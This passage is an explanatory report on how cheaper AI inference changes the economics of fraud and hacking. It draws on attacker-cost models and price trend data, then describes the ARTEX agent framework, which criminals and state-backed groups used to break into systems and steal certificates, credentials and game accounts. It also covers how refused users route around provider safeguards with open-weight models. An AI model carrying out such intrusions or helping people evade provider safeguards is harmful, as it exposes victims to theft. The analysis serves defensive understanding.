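# Falling AI inference prices: what they change about misuse, and which safeguards survive

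## What an attack costs, and where inference enters

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, as distinct from training it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge for inference by the amount of text a job consumes, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen severalfold a year since 2023. Fraudsters, propagandists and hackers pay the same prices as everyone else, or run models they have downloaded, so the fall lowers one of their costs. How much that matters depends on their other costs and on whether defenders were relying on the cost of inference to deter attackers.

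### Tokens and bills

Providers sell inference by the token, a piece of text that can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. OpenAI estimates in *Understanding and counting tokens* that 100 tokens is about 75 English words. Providers charge separate rates for input (the text a customer sends), cached input (text the model has already processed in the same job) and output. Reasoning models also write hidden tokens before the visible answer. OpenAI bills these as output, so a two-line reply can cost more than its length suggests.

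*Claude Fable 5.2* lists Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached input tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. A 300-word email is about 400 tokens, so writing one costs about 1.6 cents on the larger model and 0.2 cents on the smaller one, not counting input or reasoning tokens.

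On longer jobs, an agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) rereads the record of its earlier steps each time, so much of its input can come from the cache. Anthropic prices a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens at 70.5 cents, including eight cents for running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the price drops to 52.5 cents.

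The list price alone is a poor guide to what an attack costs. OpenAI warns that a lower price per token may not mean a lower total, because models split text into tokens differently and some write far more reasoning than others. The useful figure is the cost per finished task, which is the price per token multiplied by all the tokens used, including those in failed attempts. If an agent succeeds once in four tries and every try costs the same, a finished task costs four times as much as a single try.

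### The rest of the attacker's bill

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, spent several years asking why most internet users escape harm although most of them neglect basic precautions. His answer is that attackers have budgets too. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, counts finding victims and turning access into money among the attacker's costs, and averages the gain over all attacks, including the ones that fail. For an attack that uses AI, the bill looks something like this:

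- inference: the tokens, or the hardware and power to run a downloaded model
- model access: an account that the provider has not banned, or the markup of a reseller who supplies one
- accounts and infrastructure, such as social media profiles, phone numbers, web domains and servers
- delivery, which means getting a message past the filters to a person, or code onto a machine
- human time for choosing targets, supervising the software and taking over when it fails
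- cash-out: turning stolen data, access or a victim's trust into money the attacker can keep

The cost of cashing out is the easiest to overlook. A thief with a bank password can order a transfer, but banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. The thief therefore needs a money mule, someone who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible route. Herley estimates that a mule is good for one or two uses before transactions start to bounce, and concludes that recruiting mules, rather than stealing passwords, limits this kind of theft. He reports that stolen credentials sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. His evidence is mostly from around 2010, and recruiting mules is probably less of a constraint now for scams in which victims send cryptocurrency themselves.

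### When an attack pays

Suppose each attempt costs c, and each success brings a gain g after cash-out costs. If an attacker makes n attempts and a share p of them succeed, the profit is n(pg − c). The attacker makes money only when p exceeds c/g, the break-even success rate. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, derives the same condition using the gain net of the attempt's cost. By his condition, if 1% of the population are viable victims, attacking everyone is profitable only when a success nets more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

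In an invented example, each scam attempt costs $1.00, with 10 cents going to inference and 90 cents to accounts, delivery and an operator's time. A victim pays $500, of which money mules keep $300 and the scammer gets $200. The scammer breaks even with one victim per 200 attempts, or 0.5%. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, an attempt costs 91 cents and the scammer needs one victim per 220 attempts or so. If the mules then raise their cut to $400, the scammer needs one in about 110, even with the cheaper inference.

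If the shares are swapped, so that inference costs 90 cents and everything else costs 10, the same tenfold fall in inference prices cuts the cost of an attempt to 19 cents. The attacker then breaks even with one victim in about 1,050 attempts, or one in about 530 if the mules take the larger cut.

If inference is a share s of an attack's total cost and the price of inference falls by a factor of k, the total cost falls to 1 − s + s/k of what it was.

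| Inference's share of cost | Total cost after a tenfold fall | After a hundredfold fall | If inference were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 90.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 19% | 10.9% | 10% |

The second tenfold fall in inference prices always cuts the total cost of an attack by less than the first, both in dollars and as a percentage, because inference is by then a smaller share of the total. In the bottom row, inference drops from 90% of the total to 47% after the first fall.

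The formula assumes the attack stays the same, but attackers can change it. They can spend the savings on more attempts or longer runs. They can also use a model for work they used to pay a person to do, which lowers the human-time cost too, so the total falls by more than the formula gives.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that need effort per victim

Herley puts great weight on whether an attacker can remove the human from the work. He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, as with spam and computer viruses. An attack is non-scalable, or targeted, if its cost grows in proportion to the number of targets, as with a phishing email built on research into one person or a con that takes weeks of conversation.

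Mass attacks reach far more people than targeted ones for the same money. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) cites a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, the same money would cover an hour of minimum-wage effort on each of just 386 people. Personalising raises the yield. In one experiment Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a targeted one. But the spam campaign earned so little per email that an improvement of this size would justify spending less than $0.00002 more on each.

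At Claude Haiku 4.5's output rate, $0.00002 buys four tokens, or about three words. To write a fresh 75-word message for that sum, a spammer would need output to cost 20 cents per million tokens. But a paid model is hardest to afford for bulk spam, and a fraud that gains hundreds of dollars per success can afford a much larger token bill.

A con in which a model talks to each victim uses tokens for each one, so its cost grows in step with the number of targets and it remains non-scalable by Herley's definition. Using a model changes the cost per target. If a session the size of Anthropic's 52.5-cent example could do an hour's worth of persuading, which is a generous assumption, $2,800 would cover about 5,300 people instead of 386. That is about fourteen times as many, but still far fewer than 350 million.

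Research on targets has the same structure. Herley and Dinei Florêncio argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding the dogs' names for a million users costs far more than the information is worth. At Anthropic's current rates, one web search costs a cent, and having Haiku 4.5 read one average web page costs a quarter of a cent. A million lookups, each with one search and one page, would cost about $12,500, whether or not they found the names. Four-fifths of that is the search fee, which cheaper tokens would not reduce.

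Herley points out that when many attackers automate the same attack, they flood the market with what they steal. If mules are scarce, a larger supply of stolen bank credentials mostly lowers the value of each one. A fall in c can therefore lower g too, so the break-even rate falls less than it would if g stayed fixed.

### Why scammers filter for the gullible

Herley's 2012 paper explains why scammers kept sending emails about West African riches long after most people had come to find them comical. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but each reply opens a long exchange that someone has to conduct by hand, and that time is wasted if the target refuses to wire the money. An absurd opening puts off skeptical people early, so those who reply are the most likely to pay.

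Herley treats choosing targets as a sorting problem, in which the scammer ranks people by how promising they look and stops when the next attempt is no longer expected to make money. In his example, a success nets nine times the cost of an attempt, one person in ten is a viable victim, and the scammer can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time. The scammer then profits most by attacking 82% of the viable victims. If only one person in a hundred is viable, with the same accuracy, that share falls to about 34%, and the rest escape because they are too expensive to find.

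Cheaper inference loosens this filter, and how much again depends on inference's share of the cost of an attempt. In the one-in-a-hundred case, a tenfold fall in token prices raises the 34% to about 36% if inference is a tenth of that cost, and to about 70% if it is nine-tenths.

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that scams were limited by the labour of persuading people rather than by the number of replies, and expected language models to loosen that limit a lot. One scammer with a laptop could use a model to run hundreds or thousands of cons at once, and subtler stories would draw in people who would never have answered a Nigerian-prince email. This was a forecast without measurements, and it did not consider the cost of cash-out.

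### Who gains when computing gets cheaper

A fall in price helps different attackers in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects of more efficient computing. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys higher performance over time, so the largest spenders reach levels no one has reached before. A dangerous ability would normally appear first at the biggest developers and spread to smaller groups later, when the biggest developers already have more advanced systems.

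Pilz and colleagues' model mainly concerns the cost of developing AI models. They focus on training and assume for simplicity that each actor can use only the models it has trained itself.

Both effects also apply to running models. The access effect gets stronger, because an attacker can rent or download a model without developing one. The performance effect shows up as a better model, or more attempts, for the same money. For example, Anthropic cut its price by a fifth between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, while the score on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, rose from 32.4% to 49.1%. The delay mostly disappears. Unless the provider withholds the model or blocks the use, a paying customer can use a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, on the day of its release. Pilz and colleagues point out that big spenders can still run more copies of a model, and suggest using that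 advantage for defence.

Pilz and colleagues also describe performance ceilings, where a better model no longer does a task any better. At a ceiling, the leaders' edge shrinks and smaller actors catch up. Writing a plausible scam email is probably near such a ceiling, but finding unknown software flaws probably is not, so both effects still apply to hacking.

### Where a safeguard can act

One way to stop an attack is to make it more expensive. Herley mentions an old proposal to charge a small sum for each email, which would turn spam into a non-scalable attack. Cheaper tokens don't weaken a charge in dollars, but a barrier that relies on effort, such as a long form or a written application, becomes less effective once a model can do the writing. Herley also suggests decoys, such as phantom bank accounts, and notes that scam emails become less profitable when people who will never pay reply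 to them. Those replies waste the scammer's time, so they do less damage when software reads them.

A provider can refuse access instead. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5.2 send many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models, and security teams and life scientists can apply for looser settings. Token prices do not directly affect how well a refusal works, but a refused user can turn to substitutes, especially open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

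Detection works more slowly. Anthropic by default keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and a provider that spots misuse can close the account, so the attacker has to pay for a new one to continue. With invented figures again, a $20 replacement account adds two cents to each attempt if it lasts 1,000 attempts, and $2 if it lasts ten.

Defenders can also block a later step in the attack, after the attacker has used the model. A bank can reverse a transfer, a website can require more than a password at login, and a software maker can patch the flaw. These measures lower the attack's success rate or the attacker's gain. Cheaper tokens don't raise either one unless the attacker can also use a model to get around the block, for instance by persuading a victim to approve the login.

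## How far token prices have fallen since 2023

People who write about the price of AI may mean any of four things:

- the list price, which is what a provider charges per million tokens of a particular model
- the price at fixed ability, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score
- the cost per task, which counts every token a finished job uses
- the average price paid, which is total spending divided by total tokens, whatever models the customers chose

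From March 2023 to November 2026, the list price of OpenAI's flagship model fell by about a fifth a year. By one estimate, the price of matching GPT-4, the 2023 flagship, on hard science questions fell much faster, by 40-fold a year up to the end of 2024. Some companies' AI bills still rose because their staff had moved on to tasks that use far more tokens.

### The price of matching an older model

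In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measured how the price of a fixed level of ability changed over time. It used six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) and HumanEval (short programming problems). For each benchmark, it took an older model's score, listed the models that later reached that score at a new lowest price, and fitted an exponential trend to those prices. Epoch combines input and output prices into one number. Its figure for GPT-4, $37.50 per million tokens, corresponds to three input tokens for every output token.

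GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 Turbo beat that score for $15 per million tokens in November 2023, Claude 3 Haiku matched it for 50 cents the following March, and Gemini 1.5 Flash beat it for 13 cents in May 2024. At the end of 2024, the cheapest model that beat it was Microsoft's Phi 4, at 12 cents. Epoch's trend line through these prices falls 40-fold a year. Calculated from only the first and last prices, the fall is about 26-fold a year, and most of it came in the six months between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

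Epoch's estimates of how fast prices fell range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year across all the milestones. Going by its fitted prices, the slowest decline is for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on HumanEval and the fastest is for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond. The 900-fold rate is extrapolated to a full year from four models released over seven months, during which the price fell about 60-fold. Epoch cautions that the fastest declines all came in the last year of its data and may not persist.

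A group at MIT found a much slower fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put it at 5-fold to 10-fold a year for the models that gave the best value at each score. They priced whole benchmark runs, multiplying the tokens each model used on the test by the lowest token price on offer at the time. Then they fitted this equation:

log(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

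Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the cost at a fixed score, so the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. A fivefold yearly fall means a β₂ of about −1.6, and a tenfold fall about −2.3.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the gap between their estimate and Epoch's. Epoch tracked only the price per token, while they also counted how many tokens each model used, and newer reasoning models use many more. Their data start in April 2024, so they miss the early period when prices for a new technology may have dropped fastest. In Epoch's data, the price of matching GPT-4 on science questions had finished its steepest fall by May 2024. Gundlach and colleagues also fitted their trend to almost ten times as many models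 per benchmark, so any one cheap release affects it less.

The MIT estimate is the better guide to an attacker's bill, since an attacker pays for every token a job takes. But it is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, which is the closest of the study's three benchmarks to hacking. The estimate for that benchmark is based on only 21 prices from 19 models, and its error range includes the possibility that prices did not fall at all.

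### Competition, hardware and algorithms

A price can fall because sellers accept thinner margins, because chips get cheaper, or because a model needs less computation to do the same work. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes using open-weight models. Anyone can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and the price trend should exclude most of the effect of shrinking margins. The researchers divide that trend by the fall in hardware prices and attribute the remaining decline, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms. Any error in accounting for margins or hardware prices also affects that figure.

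Competition does show up in their data. Among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, closed-model prices dropped suddenly, but open-weight prices did not follow. OpenAI's July 2026 cuts look similar. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, the company lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model, by roughly 80% three weeks after launch. OpenAI credited efficiency gains, and Axios noted the pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running log of model prices, quotes OpenAI as saying that one set of engineering improvements reduced serving costs by 20%, so a good deal of the 80% price cut probably came out of OpenAI's profit margin.

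Prices also fall faster for more demanding tasks. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their score on GPQA Diamond and found that the cost of a top-band score fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. Abilities that have only just appeared get cheaper faster than those every small model already has.

### List prices at the frontier

The price of the best available model has fallen much more slowly than 5-fold a year. In 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. Microsoft Azure's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* (2023) lists the same rates for Microsoft's cloud customers from April of that year. In November 2026 OpenAI charged $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the same as Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5.2. Over three years and eight months, the input price of a frontier model fell by a factor of 3.75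 and the output price by a factor of only 1.5.

Between those two points, the price fell and then rose. By Epoch's combined measure, the price of OpenAI's flagship fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $4.38 in August 2024, when the company released a cheaper version of GPT-4o. It reached its lowest point a year later with GPT-5. ModelPricing's *OpenAI API Pricing* and TestingCatalog (2025) list the rates for the GPT-5 series, and the last column of the table applies Epoch's mix of three input tokens to one output token.

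| Model | Released | Input, per million | Output, per million | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30.00 | $60 | $37.50 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | $3.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 | $4.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | early 2026 | $2.50 | $15 | $5.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5.00 | $30 | $11.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10.00 | $50 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8.00 | $40 | $16.00 |

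The combined price of OpenAI's flagship rose almost sixfold in 13 months, partly because the company added a more expensive tier, GPT-6 Astra, while still selling cheaper models. GPT-6 Sol, the next model down, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, close to GPT-5's price. Anthropic also added a higher tier in June 2026, launching Fable 5 at twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8, which it still sells for $5 and $25.

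Competition then lowered top-tier prices slightly. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 9 November that Anthropic had priced Fable 5.2 at 20% below GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI matched the price eight days later. Some low prices were temporary from the start. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10 and scheduled the prices to double on 1 December.

Many customers pay less than the list price. OpenAI takes 40% off the token rates of some models for background jobs that can wait up to eight hours, which would suit a fraudster who drafts messages overnight. Subscriptions have offered larger discounts. Willison estimated in June 2026 that a $100 monthly plan from either OpenAI or Anthropic was covering about $1,000 worth of tokens at list prices.

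### Cached input

The steepest recent price cuts for frontier models were to cached input. GPT-4's 2023 price list had no cached rate, so a customer who sent the same text twice paid full price both times. Anthropic cut its cached rate by 75%, to 25 cents per million tokens, with Fable 5.1 in September 2026 (van Weelie, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with 75% cheaper cache reads*). It cut the rate again to 20 cents with Fable 5.2. OpenAI cut its cached rate from $1.00 on GPT-6 Astra to 40 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra. On Fable 5.2, reading a token from the cache now costs one-fortieth as much as reading it for the first time.

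These cuts matter most for agents. Willison published the breakdown for a day's work with Fable 5 in June 2026, almost all of it one long coding session:

| Type of token | Tokens | Cost at Fable 5 rates | Cost at Fable 5.2 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 57.6 million | $57.60 | $11.52 |
| Writing new text to the cache | 769,300 | $9.62 | $7.69 |
| Other input | 64,400 | $0.64 | $0.52 |
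| Output | 300,900 | $15.05 | $12.04 |
| Total | 58.7 million | about $83 | about $32 |

The last column assumes that Anthropic still charges 1.25 times the input rate to store text in the cache, as it does for Opus 4.8. If so, the same tokens became 62% cheaper in five months, while the headline rates fell by only 20%. At GPT-4's 2023 rates, with no discount for rereading, the tokens would have cost about $1,770. GPT-4 could not have done the job, because the version sold at that price could hold only about 8,000 tokens at a time. Still, the frontier price of long agent runs has fallen much further than the headline rates.

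### The cheap end

In 2023 the cheap option was GPT-3.5 Turbo, at $2 per million tokens. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 for input and $6 for output, then cut the price in July to 20 cents and $1.20. It now lists the successor, GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents and 50 cents. Willison notes that Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember have the same starting price, one-eightieth of Fable 5.2's. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much as Haiku 4.5, so the output tokens for a 300-word email now cost 0.02 cents instead of 0.2.

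The Chinese company DeepSeek sells open-weight models called Flash at similar prices. V4 Flash launched in April 2026 at 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output, according to Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API Pricing* (2026). Its successor, V4.1 Flash, is more expensive. Its off-peak rates are 15 cents for input, 0.3 cents for cached input and 60 cents for output, and all rates double at peak hours (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, 2026).

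Other companies can also host these models, and some charge less than DeepSeek. On 26 November 2026, V4 Flash cost 6 cents for input and 18 cents for output on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). Doubleword, a host that specialises in non-urgent jobs, charges 5 cents for input and 9 cents for output if the customer is willing to wait up to 24 hours for an answer.

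Quoted prices like these can change quickly or be wrong. In two days that same week, OpenRouter's price for V4.1 Flash rose from 3 to 15 cents for input and from 20 to 60 cents for output. ModelIndex's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) compared 31 hosts and advertised a best price of 1.8 cents for input and 18 cents for output, both from Relace. Relace actually charged $1.00 for output.

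The price of the cheapest tokens has barely changed in two years, but it now buys a better model. By Epoch's mix of input and output, V4 Flash costs 9 cents per million tokens on OpenRouter, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B cost 7 cents in October 2024. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B roughly matched GPT-4 in users' votes. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash with benchmark scores above GPT-5.6 Sol's, although Franzen says early outside evidence points to good value rather than a clear lead.

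Even so, the lowest prices are now low enough to matter for bulk spam. V4 Flash's output costs 18 cents per million tokens, just under the 20 cents at which Herley's spammer could afford a new message for every recipient, but that leaves almost nothing for input tokens. At Doubleword's overnight rate, the spammer could also afford a prompt of about 200 tokens.

### Why a task can cost more while tokens cost less

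Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that an agent's bill grows with the square of the session's length because the agent rereads its whole record at every step. If each step adds *a* tokens to the record, the model has read *a* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens after *n* steps. At 1,000 tokens per step, a 10-step job reads 55,000 tokens and a 100-step job reads 5.05 million, about 92 times as many.

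At GPT-6.2 Astra's full input rate, the input for the 100-step job would cost about $40. With caching it costs about $3, of which $1 is for storing new text and $2 is for rereading old text. Caching makes long jobs affordable, and customers have responded by running longer jobs. Willison wrote in April 2026 that heavy users were using ten times as many tokens as they had six months earlier. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool.

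Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a given benchmark had stayed flat or risen since 2024, even though the price of reaching any particular score was falling fast. Testers kept moving to larger models that reason at greater length, and running SWE-bench Verified on some of them cost thousands of dollars.

Two models with identical list prices can also have very different bills. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a standard set of tasks on each new model and publishes the total cost. Willison reproduces its figures from October 2026:

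| Model | List price, input and output | Score | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50 | 53 | $13,129 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | 53 | $5,324 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2 and $10 | 53 | $2,407 |

Among small models, Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember start at the same token price and score nearly the same at their second-highest and highest reasoning settings, but a task costs 25 cents on Haiku and 12 to 14 cents on Ember. Models with different token prices can also cost about the same per task. MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Astra used about a third as many on coding tasks, so the cost per task was about the same.

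A provider can also raise the cost of a job without changing its list price. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same standard per-token rates as Sonnet 4.6 but changed how it divides text into tokens. When Willison ran the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through both models, he got 2,356 tokens with Sonnet 4.6 and 3,341 with Sonnet 5, an increase of 42%.

### What businesses pay on average

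By October 2026, the average price paid for tokens had fallen 54% from its late-May peak of $2.07 per million, to less than a dollar, according to an index from Silicon Data, a firm that tracks computing prices (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). A second index, from the corporate spending company Ramp, was down 48% from its late-February peak of $1.22.

Silicon Data weights prices by how much customers use each model, so its index drops when they switch to cheaper ones. Neither figure therefore means that a given model's price halved. If a company buys all its tokens at $2 and then moves half of its work to a model at 20 cents, its average price falls by 45% even though no provider has changed its prices. Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, attributes part of the decline to customers moving from frontier models to open-weight ones, and part to price cuts by the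 large AI companies.

Ramp's index covers only spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so a switch to DeepSeek cannot lower it directly. Price cuts or a switch to the two companies' smaller models can. Caching also lowers the average. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that long agent sessions contribute to the decline because so much of their input is cached. Willison's June session cost an average of $1.41 per million tokens on a model with list prices of $10 and $50, because 98% of the tokens were cached input. If a business replaces short chats with sessions like that one, its average price per token falls but its total bill rises.

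Ramp also found that business spending on tokens was flat in August and September 2026 while token use kept rising. The indexes help investors judge whether AI companies' revenue will grow. They are much less useful for assessing attackers, because a fraudster who was already using the cheapest adequate model gains nothing when large companies switch to it.

### Which price matters for misuse

For an attack that models can already carry out, the relevant measure is the price per finished task at a fixed level of ability, because the attacker will pick the cheapest model that is good enough. If the 5-fold to 10-fold annual fall holds for such an attack, one that costs $1,000 in inference today will cost $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two years.

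Prices fall more slowly once small models can do the job, as the 1.7-fold rate for the lowest scores suggests, and by then there may be little left to save. At 0.02 cents per scam email, for example, another tenfold drop in price would save the scammer less than $200 on a million emails.

For attacks that only the newest models can carry out, such as finding certain unknown software flaws, the relevant price is that of frontier models. That price per token rose steeply between August 2025 and September 2026, but the newer models could also do work that no earlier model could do at any price. Hacking requires long agent runs, whose cost depends more on the cached rate and the number of tokens than on the headline rate. The tests that put a price on a hack include both factors.

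Attacks that first require a frontier model soon become cheaper. The price of top scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold per year, which suggests that an ability can go from expensive to cheap within a year or so of first appearing. Open-weight models also follow the frontier by some months. All of these rates come from exams and coding tests, though. Nobody has measured a comparable price trend for fraud or persuasion, where success depends on how a victim responds.

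## The ARTEX hacking campaigns and their token bills

ARTEX is a program in which AI agents try to break into computer systems. Its intended users are penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weak points. During 2026, criminals and state-backed hackers also started using it. Some of the criminals left their records open on the internet, so outsiders can estimate how much they spent on tokens and compare that with what they stole.

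### From testing tool to attack tool

An operator types a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents plan the work, run hacking software, check the results and report back. ARTEX has no model of its own. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the operator connects it to an outside model such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi. The original code was free, so the main running costs are a server and tokens.

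A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and the FBI traces malicious use back to at least August. In one set of attacks, hackers targeted South Korean financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reported that the developer acknowledged the abuse on 8 October, denied responsibility for any crimes and eventually removed the code.

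By then other people had copies. An English translation went up on GitHub the same day, and the FBI also mentions a commercial version. The Hacker News (2026), in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*, reports the security company Intezer's count of ARTEX consoles, the web pages operators use to control the agents. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared on the open internet in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal.

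Many of those consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers. Intezer also counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server counts twice. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports a search that found more than 1,400 exposed installations, at least a tenth of them used alongside other malicious tools. The share used by criminals may be higher, since a criminal can run ARTEX by itself.

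### State-backed users

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool. *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) links four of them to China and two to North Korea. One of the Chinese groups is Salt Typhoon, which US agencies believe broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. Another, Storm-3358, is after money and began using ARTEX against financial companies in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

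The groups use ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as mapping networks, attacking passwords and exploiting flaws in web applications. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in it. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) separately describes attackers who had the agents search public code for credentials programmers had left in it.

The largest documented case is a supply-chain attack, in which hackers go through a supplier to reach its customers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to Storm-0940, which reached customers of the software company ConnectWise. The attackers reached more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer environments), making 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, according to Kapko (2026) in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain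 attack to China-state aligned threat group*. The press has also reported that hackers used ARTEX against the CIA and two other US intelligence agencies. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, treats these reports as allegations.

Nobody has published a token bill for any of the state-backed campaigns. A government that already pays a team of hackers could probably afford frontier models, so ARTEX mostly saves it time. The FBI says attackers in some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

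### Ten open databases

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports that by early November 2026 the security company had identified 2,557 systems that were hosting ARTEX or had hosted it. It could still reach 1,608 of them. On ten, the operators had misconfigured the software so that anyone could read the whole database. Check Point could see which models these operators used, what they told the agents to do, and what the agents then did on their own (Gibson, 2026, *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*).

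After setting a goal, most operators only checked on progress, asked whether the agents had got into a target, and occasionally changed the priorities. This matters because human time is normally one of an attacker's larger expenses.

The ten installations are 0.4% of those Check Point identified, and they are not a random sample. People who leave their own database open may be worse than average at choosing targets or selling what they steal, so more careful hackers may get more for their tokens. Earlier evidence has a similar bias, because every operation in Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*, which covers March and April 2026, came to light through the attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI providers.

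Check Point, Microsoft and Intezer all sell security products and benefit when customers worry about AI attacks, which is a reason to be wary of their broad claims about scale. This matters less for the campaign accounts, which include several results embarrassing to the attackers that a company trying to frighten people could have left out.

### 36 billion tokens for three certificates

The most expensive of the three campaigns ran from 14 to 29 October. *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on Check Point's investigation, gives its costs and results. The operator used agents to attack ten services that sell signing certificates for iPhone apps. An iPhone checks an app's signature before running it, so a working certificate is useful for distributing apps outside Apple's App Store.

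The agents got in through weak passwords and flaws in web applications, and stole more than 300 certificates along with their passwords. Only three of the certificates still worked. Over the two weeks the models processed 36 billion tokens, about 600 times as many as in Willison's day of coding with Fable 5. The estimated cost was $700 to $1,500, or at most $5 per stolen certificate and $233 to $500 per working one.

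Dividing the cost by the tokens gives a price of 2 to 4 cents per million:

$700 ÷ 36,000 million tokens = 1.9 cents per million

$1,500 ÷ 36,000 million tokens = 4.2 cents per million

Models from DeepSeek's Flash family appeared most often in the ten databases, and a price this low is consistent with their use if the agents were mostly rereading their own records. If half a percent of the tokens were output, as in Willison's session, then between 75% and 97% must have been cached input at DeepSeek's own rates for V4.1 Flash. The share depends on whether peak prices applied and which end of the cost estimate is right.

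The dollar figures are estimates, and the operator may have paid a different amount. For example, the tokens would have been free on a stolen account, and a reseller might have charged a markup.

### 6,000 game accounts for a few hundred dollars

A second operator targeted sites that trade in hacked game accounts. In five days, the agents attacked 13 sites and found more than 190,000 sets of login details for *Honor of Kings*, a popular Chinese mobile game. About 3.3% of a sample still worked, so the researchers estimated that the operator had roughly 6,000 usable accounts.

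Antipov puts the cost at $180 to $360, or 3 to 6 cents per working account. This campaign probably had the best return of the three, although the estimate leaves out the work after the theft. Someone has to find the 6,000 working logins among the 190,000, then sell the accounts before their owners or the game company takes them back. Selling thousands at once could also push the price down, as Herley argued about stolen bank passwords.

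### 292 objectives and no money

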